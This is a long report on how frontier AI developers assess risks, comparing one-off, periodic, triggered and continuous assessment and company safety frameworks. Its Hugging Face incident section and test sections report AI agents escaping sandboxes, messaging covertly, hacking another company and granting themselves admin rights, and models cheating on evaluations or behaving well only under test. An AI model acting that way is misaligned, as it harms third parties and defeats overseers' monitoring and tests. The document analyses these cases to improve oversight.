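# Ongoing and one-off risk management at AI developers, and voluntary frameworks beyond the law

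## What risk management and voluntary frameworks are

Risk management is how an organisation identifies what harm its products or activities could cause, judges how likely and severe that harm is, and reduces the risk to a level it accepts. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have done this for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, started recently, and much of what they do about severe risks is based on policies they wrote themselves.

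A developer can assess a model once, usually just before release, or keep assessing it while training continues, customers find new uses and engineers connect new tools. The developer may do either because a law requires it, because it promised a government it would, or because its own policy commits it to doing so.

### The risk management cycle

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Most risk management standards add monitoring and review, which run alongside all five. Standards differ on what "risk" means. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Safety standards define it as the probability and severity of harm to people, and the paper prioritises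 this narrower sense for frontier AI.

Suppose a developer is preparing a new chatbot and worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. In planning, the developer decides what it is assessing and how much risk is too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, includes a capability threshold for this case, meaning a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. Setting the threshold before testing matters because a company that waits for the results can set it just above them.

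Identification means listing the routes to harm. A novice might ask the chatbot for instructions. A more determined user might find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals. A thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model without safeguards. It is easy to miss some routes, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not work through misuse scenarios systematically.

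In analysis, the developer gathers evidence on how likely and how severe each outcome is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) how Anthropic did this for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran uplift trials, which test how much access to the model helps novices. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory biology questions. These tests measure the model's ability, and to estimate risk from them a developer must also argue how many people would try to cause harm and what would stop them. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) that company policies often leave that argument implicit.

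In evaluation, the developer compares the results with the threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, or hold it back. The results may well be ambiguous. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, three leading developers had not shown that their new models exceeded the threshold, but put stronger safeguards on them because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon.

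The next step is mitigation. For this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users such as vetted researchers. It also uses security controls against theft of the weights. The developer should then assess the remaining risk.

Review continues after release. Anthropic lists red-teaming (attacking the system to find its weaknesses), payments to outsiders who report flaws, and intelligence about likely attackers. If one of these reveals a jailbreak that works reliably, the safeguards are weaker than the developer assumed when it approved the release, and it has to redo the analysis to account for this.

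### Four timings of assessment

How often a developer goes round this cycle depends on what starts an assessment.

- A **one-off assessment** takes place at a single point, usually before release, and the developer does not plan to repeat it.
- A **periodic assessment** recurs on a fixed schedule, such as every six months.
- An **event-triggered assessment** starts when a defined event occurs, such as a new capability or an incident.
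- A **continuous assessment** has no planned end and draws on live evidence.

Ongoing risk management is any mix of periodic, event-triggered and continuous assessment, together with action on the results.

One company can use all four, as Anthropic has. Its online record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a one-off judgement from February 2026 that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. The company conceded that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence. It also made periodic assessments, originally every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Since February 2026 its periodic assessment has been the Risk Report, which is public and covers all the company's models in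 scope. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the schedule as every three to six months.

For event-triggered assessment, Anthropic promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that is clearly more capable. It also has rules for "off-cycle" updates on single models between Risk Reports. For continuous assessment, it relies on classifiers that check conversations as they happen. Its 2024 plans added a slower second layer, in which a model that needs little compute scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model.

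Ongoing monitoring and scheduled testing detect different problems. A classifier that screens for weapons questions will catch attempted misuse within seconds, but it will not reveal that the model has become good at something nobody thought to monitor. A scheduled round of tests might reveal that, but months after the model gained the ability.

### Who writes the rules, who checks, and what follows a breach

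AI "standards", "commitments" and "frameworks" differ a good deal in what a company risks by ignoring them, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | A regulator or a court | Penalties or orders |
| Technical standard | A standards body, by consensus | The organisation's own auditors, plus outside certifiers if it wants a certificate | Corrective action, or a failed certification |
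| Government-brokered pledge | Governments and companies | Nobody with power to demand evidence | Bad publicity |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company's officers and board, and any outsiders it invites | Whatever the company decides, and perhaps bad publicity |

A safety framework, in the last row, is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is one. Any promise in it that the law did not require is a voluntary commitment, and so is a pledge to a government. When Anthropic missed its three-month deadline, it reported the lapse and set the new deadline itself. A pledge to a government does not necessarily bring more pressure. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute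 the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to, and the visible consequence was the news story.

The main practical attraction of company frameworks is that companies can revise them quickly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, according to a 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, while Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. A document that changes this quickly can keep up with the technology, but the company can also drop a rule that has become inconvenient.

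The rows of the table also overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so parts of what began as self-regulation (rules an industry or company sets and enforces for itself) now have legal force in that state. Anthropic describes its own policy as voluntary and deals with statutory duties in separate documents.

A law may still leave companies to assess their own risks. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares the EU's AI Act, US federal guidance and the voluntary pledges of 2023, and finds that they mostly leave this assessment to developers and deployers. Even the EU Act requires external evaluation only where AI is a safety component of a product or is itself such a product. The essay draws on regulatory scholars who argue that firms, however sincere, lack the independence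 to monitor themselves. Other scholars it cites reply that only the companies have the expertise and resources to do it, so they are the only realistic choice. Both points seem right, and together they support letting companies do the testing while someone else checks it.

### The NIST and ISO documents

Three general documents on AI risk come up constantly in this field, and all three treat assessment as something to repeat.

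The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) under a 2020 act of Congress. It does not fit neatly into the table above because a government agency wrote it, but its use is voluntary and no one checks compliance. Its four functions are "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (a system's context and possible impacts), "measure" (testing and tracking) and "manage" (acting on the results). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that sets out these functions, advises organisations to manage risk continuously and to test systems before deployment and regularly in operation. It leaves each organisation to decide how often to hold a periodic review. NIST is now revising the framework, after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

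ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur", but does not set the interval or define a significant change. Another clause requires a method that gives comparable results each time, because otherwise it would be hard to tell from a second assessment whether the risk had grown. Companies can seek certification, and a guide from the consultancy ISO 42001 Consultant says outside auditors tend to examine the risk assessment clauses hardest.

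ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance but imposes no requirements. It follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice specific to AI. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), contains the same text. One of its principles is that risk management should be "dynamic", because AI systems change through continued learning and refinement, customers' expectations shift quickly, and the law keeps changing.

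Neither ISO document was written with frontier models in mind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the existing AI standards mostly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task, where an assessor can write down what the system is for. Company frameworks address frontier models directly, but they often omit things the standards require, such as a definition of risk and a reason for where a threshold is set.

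### From the 2023 pledges to today's frameworks

On 21 July 2023 the US government announced the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises:

- to test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts;
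- to share information on managing risks;
- to protect unreleased model weights;
- to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content;
- to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- to prioritise research on risks to society;
- to build AI that helps with major social problems.

The companies promised to test before release. According to the text, problems may persist afterwards, but the remedy offered is a channel for outsiders to report them, with no promise of further testing by the companies.

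Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* two months later, on 19 September 2023. METR had introduced the idea of such policies that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Of the companies that had pledged to write a policy, these three were still the only ones with detailed policies in the summer of 2024, according to an earlier edition of the same survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

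That pledge came from a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations, including companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would also set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text allows their approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

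The Seoul text went much further than the White House text on the timing of risk assessments, but it did not specify how often developers should reassess risks, and it created no body to check whether they did.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled within the year. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. All twelve include safeguards on deployment and a procedure for updating the framework. Nine have capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR found that all the frameworks except those from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA address when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

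## Why a single risk assessment goes out of date

A risk assessment covers a particular version of a model, the tools and safeguards it has, and the ways people use and attack it at the time. All of these can change within months, so an assessment that was right at first may become wrong. Some risks also arise while the developer is training and testing a model, before there is any release to assess.

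### Updates to the model and its tools

Developers often keep improving a model after outsiders have tested it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack two simulated company networks. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer version. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reported that the newer version completed one attack in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Anyone relying on the first round of tests would have underestimated the newer version.

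A model can also do more without further training if it is allowed more tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and writes, because a cap on tokens limits how long it can work on a problem. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes an experiment with GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model. At first the model had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, meaning that it succeeded half the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert that long. When the experimenters reran the tasks it had failed with ten million tokens, the time horizon rose to 10.5 hours. AISI caps its own tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but an attacker with enough money can use more, and AISI warns that its cap understates what models can do.

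The software around a model affects how the model behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model breaks into computer infrastructure while working on a cybersecurity problem. The rate of break-ins can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. So a reassuring result from inside ChatGPT may not hold in a research environment, or for a customer who builds different software around the model.

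### New uses, new surroundings and new attacks

Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a general-purpose model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems it feeds into. Users can change all three after release. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used its model Claude to break complex cyberattacks into steps and to automate 80–90% of an espionage campaign. Even if tests before release had shown that Claude had the necessary skills, they could not have shown that someone would organise a campaign around them.

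A risk assessment can go out of date even if the developer and its customers do nothing new, because the other models available change. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. A change like this can make an old estimate of risk too high or too low. Once a free model offers attackers the same help, a closed model adds less risk of its own. But if a developer is restricting a model to give defenders a head start, they now have less time than it planned.

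Attackers also learn how to get past safeguards. According to Computer Weekly, AISI's testers got around the protections of every system they tried. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours. That is progress, but a determined attacker can easily spend several hours and then share the method with others. A finding that safeguards hold covers only the attacks the testers tried, and people discover new ones after release.

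### What a release check misses: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers so they could cheat on a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws (Fortune, 2026).

The trouble had begun in May and June, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. They worked as agents, taking actions on a computer to complete tasks, and OpenAI had tried to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents got round both restrictions and began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about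 the messages or understand what they meant. Staff repaired the service and testing resumed. Within days the agents were exchanging messages again, and by 11 July they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI investigated after one of its security alerts on 19 July and linked the intrusion to its models the next day.

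A research prototype did most of this. In an update to its first account, OpenAI (2026) stated that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. A pre-release check would not have covered the prototype, because it was never going to be released.

The harm also arose during the kind of testing that release checks rely on. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved those monitors with hindsight.

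OpenAI also reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the prototype. Prohibited communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them had both become more common as the run went on. A developer that looked for such trends during training could act on them before giving the finished model a hacking test.

Assessing each model separately would not have been enough either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator.

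More frequent assessment would not have solved everything, because people at OpenAI had seen warning signs but the information did not reach those who restarted the tests. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately. Outsiders had little chance to spot the weaknesses beforehand. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, without seeing a developer's live internal systems.

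### Tests that wear out

A test can only distinguish between models that get some of it right and some wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that a good model and an extremely good one will both score 100% on an easy test, and that models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the range where scores are informative. AISI's cyber tests include six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, despite the token cap. Results like these show that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure, but not how much more capable it is.

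METR has the same problem with software tasks. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this is because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. A developer whose threshold fell within that range could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

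Harder tests would help, but people still have to make them, which is slow. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the METR update that this article covers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

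Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave well only during the test, so the assessor would not see how they behave in ordinary use. METR raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents read the published paper and code behind their test and reasoned about how the grader would judge them. Many kept attacking for days after they had the answer because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. A test that worked on models unaware of it may therefore need replacing once models can detect it, even if its questions are still hard enough.

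### How much can change between assessments

If a capability doubles every *d* months and a developer assesses it every *T* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between assessments. With a doubling time of four months, that factor is about 2.8 (2^1.5) for assessments six months apart and 8 (2^3) for assessments a year apart.

A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that the time horizon on software tasks has doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 131 days if measured from 2023 and every 89 days if measured from 2024. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a new one.

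| Estimate of doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025: 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| METR, software tasks since 2019: 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026: 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since 2023: 131 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
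| METR, software tasks since 2024: 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |

The pace may have risen since. METR's latest update, from November 2026, found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this figure with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a capability's doubling time fell from four months to two, it would grow 64-fold in a year instead of 8-fold.

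The formula describes the best model a developer has at any given time, not one fixed model. It also assumes smooth growth, but capability tends to jump when a new model arrives. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the formula would have predicted less than eight. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

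The argument also assumes that the doubling time is right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time would put a year's growth between 6.6 and 10 times, which makes little difference to the argument.

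A time horizon eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pace of progress also varies between fields. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so these doubling times may be a poor guide to how quickly models are getting better at helping people make biological weapons.

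A safer way to use the arithmetic is to compare the assessment interval, *T*, with the doubling time, *d*. If *T* is longer, the capability will more than double before the next assessment. A yearly interval is longer than every estimated doubling time in the table, and a six-monthly interval is longer than three of the five. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues reached a similar view of their own yearly report, the *International AI Safety Report*, in an article titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

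The interval between assessments also determines how long a problem can go unnoticed. If a change is equally likely to happen at any moment, the next assessment begins half an interval later on average, and running the tests and reporting the results adds to the delay. METR's time horizon evaluations, for example, take at least one to two weeks. If assessments begin every six months and take two weeks to run and report, the results arrive about three and a half months after a change on average, and six and a half months after one that happens just after an assessment begins.

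OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and the alert that exposed them came 54 days later. Assessments every three months would have found the problem after about 45 days on average, even with no reporting delay. The agents resumed exchanging messages on 8 July and entered Hugging Face only three days later. No practical schedule of periodic assessments is likely to catch something that fast.

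### Objections to continuous assessment

The most practical objection to repeated assessment is the time and staff it requires. A METR time horizon evaluation consists of about 1,000 test runs, which in theory take a day but in practice take longer, because equipment fails, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious results for cheating. METR lacks the capacity to evaluate every release, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon figure included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Outside assessors also take up developers' staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow or displace other work.

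For continuous assessment, a developer can run cheap automated checks all the time and save expensive tests for scheduled reviews, or for when a check finds something odd. The consequences of missing a problem also belong in the comparison. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

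A monitor can also produce too many alerts for staff to review properly. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones. Reviewing each alert for half an hour would take about 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. Staff would probably start closing alerts without reading them properly.

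This objection is right about monitors that send every alert to a person. A second automated check that removed 99% of the false alarms would leave about ten, which a small team could handle, as long as it did not also remove real ones. OpenAI keeps its strictest response for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Setting this rule in advance seems sensible because agents can do a lot of damage within hours.

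Continuous assessment may also leave no clear moment of decision. A developer that is always gathering evidence can always put off acting on it, and responsibility can be spread so widely that no one person has to say yes or no. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this objection. There was an obvious moment to decide, when testing was about to resume in July, but the people in charge did not have the information from May. A developer needs to gather evidence continuously and to set fixed points at which a named person has to review it. These should include release, the start of a large training run, and restarting after an incident.

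Companies and their customers also want legal certainty. A business that builds a product on a model needs some assurance that the model will still be available next month, and planning is difficult if any new finding can reopen an approval. The developer can reduce this problem by stating at the outset what would reopen the question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar approach by Anthropic, whose pilot report argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low and that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a defined scope. Conditions make an approval less reassuring but more honest, because an unconditional approval can stay valid on paper long after the model has changed.

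The hardest objection to answer is that **monitoring covers only what it was designed to measure**. Frequent results can make a developer confident about a risk it is measuring badly. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on these grounds. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. Repeating the same survey every month would not have helped. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

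Continuous monitoring covers only the questions it was designed to answer. Developers therefore also need periodic reviews of what the existing measures leave out, preferably by someone who did not design them. Reviewers should be free to follow up unexpected findings.

### When periodic assessment is enough

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of how developers use AI internally. They would accept periodic reviews, with follow-up after important events, only as a temporary substitute. The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to dispute that internal agents with access to important systems need continuous assessment. Scheduled reviews may be enough for other risks.

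Whether periodic assessment is enough depends largely on how far a model is from being dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at ten times its present ability in some field. If that ability doubles every four months, the danger point is about 13 months away, and a developer that tests every six months has two more chances to detect the risk beforehand. If it doubles every three months, the danger point is ten months away and the developer has only one more chance, which a sudden jump in ability could remove. Periodic assessment therefore suits capabilities that are well below a threshold and growing slowly. It also suits a model that the developer has stopped changing and that customers use for a narrow purpose with a fixed set of tools. In both cases the developer still needs a rule for reassessing early if something unexpected happens.

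The check before release is still necessary. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Some of the most informative evidence also comes from trials with human participants, which take too long to run continuously. A check before release also lets the developer add safeguards before exposing anyone to the model, as OpenAI did in 2025 for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Finally, the developer needs a full assessment at release as a baseline for later monitoring, so that it can measure how far the model or its use has changed.

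## How developers decide when to reassess

Most frontier developers decide when to reassess a model using some mix of fixed dates, triggering events and live monitoring, because each misses things the others would catch.

### Calendars

The main advantage of a fixed date is that nobody has to decide whether to hold an assessment. When the date comes, staff gather test results, incident records and information about safeguards for the models in scope, and senior managers approve a report on the remaining risk. Outsiders can easily see if a company misses the date. According to METR, Microsoft checks each model in scope for frontier capabilities at least every six months, and takes a closer look at any model that has them. Six months is also the longest interval that the EU's Code of Practice allows for a company's most capable models. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate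 its systems every quarter.

Assessments on a fixed schedule can come too late or too often. A model might gain a dangerous ability the day after an assessment, or hardly change for a year while staff repeat the same tests. More frequent assessments help only if staff have time to do them properly, as Anthropic found with its three-month rounds.

### Triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, relies mainly on specific events to trigger a reassessment. Version 2, from April 2025, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how customers can use an existing model, for example by letting them fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and when a small update makes a model unexpectedly capable. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model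 can do, because people keep finding ways to make it do more.

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, which it judges partly with automated benchmarks. Using a quick test to decide whether to run a full assessment saves a lot of effort, but if the quick test measures the wrong thing, the full assessment may never happen. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold. This presumption is reasonable only if the benchmarks closely track the dangerous ability.

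Someone also has to judge whether the event has happened. Words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and the person judging usually works for the company that would pay for the assessment and any new safeguards. GovAI reports an argument that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

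OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows a trigger working fairly well. The company's framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which a model meets if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Before it had proof, OpenAI extended live monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. After further tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that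 the model met the threshold.

### Triggers based on training compute

The earliest frameworks used a trigger based on effective compute, which engineers could calculate. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

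OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic used a fourfold increase. Its first policy also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the threshold. In theory, the next assessment would come at four times the effective compute, before the model could cross the threshold at six.

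A compute trigger also has an advantage over a fixed schedule because it prompts reassessment sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it takes 7.6 months to grow fourfold. If the exponential growth rate doubles, to 81-fold a year, it takes 3.8 months. A company that tests every six months would have to notice the change and shorten the interval itself.

The safety margin did not work in practice. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict how much a given increase in scale would improve a model's abilities. It dropped the sixfold figure and kept the fourfold trigger. Fine-tuning and better tools also caused difficulty because they can make a model much more capable with little extra training compute. Anthropic had no good measure of their effect,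 so it used time instead and called for a full assessment once six months of such improvements had accumulated.

The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no compute trigger and now rely on judgements about whether a model is significantly more capable. This approach suits models that improve in many ways at once, but is harder for outsiders to check than a numerical threshold. Naver still brings its quarterly evaluation forward if performance has risen sixfold, and uses computing power as one indicator of that rise.

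### Live monitoring

A live monitor checks a model's activity as it happens and raises alerts, which may lead staff to stop the model or start a fuller assessment. In OpenAI's current arrangement, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

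Staff make most of the decisions in advance, when they choose what to monitor and how serious a problem must be to alert the people on call. Those people then have to decide quickly, often with incomplete information.

Gaps in monitoring coverage are a serious weakness. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic did not notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a security-focused blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. When a monitor raises no alerts, staff cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has a gap in coverage unless they test it.

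### Four frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's safeguards during research, internal deployment and release. The table uses version 2 of OpenAI's framework and the versions of Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks that were in force in December 2025.

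| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule** | Risk Report every 3–6 months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | Capability check at least every 6 months |
| **Triggers** | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | New frontier release, major change in how a model is deployed, or unexpected jump in capability | First external release, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities | Stages of training, planned deployment, or signs of frontier capability |
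| **Internal deployment** | Models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports | Agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI never releases them | Large-scale internal use of models that reach advanced thresholds for automating AI research | Checks begin during training |
| **Who signs off** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
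| **What it publishes** | Redacted Risk Reports and analyses of single models | Findings with each frontier release | Model cards, with separate safety reports for some models | Capabilities, limits and risk classification |

Of the four, only Anthropic has a fixed schedule for publishing an assessment of its overall risk. Microsoft's schedule is for internal checks. The other two publish mainly when they release something, so the public may learn little about a powerful model that a company uses for months in its own research. Each company's own people make the final decision.

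### Anthropic's rules, step by step

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on its coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this rule in July 2026 so that staff would not have to work last-minute changes into a long document. It published the second report, a 186-page document, on 14 August, the full 30 days after the coverage date of 15 July.

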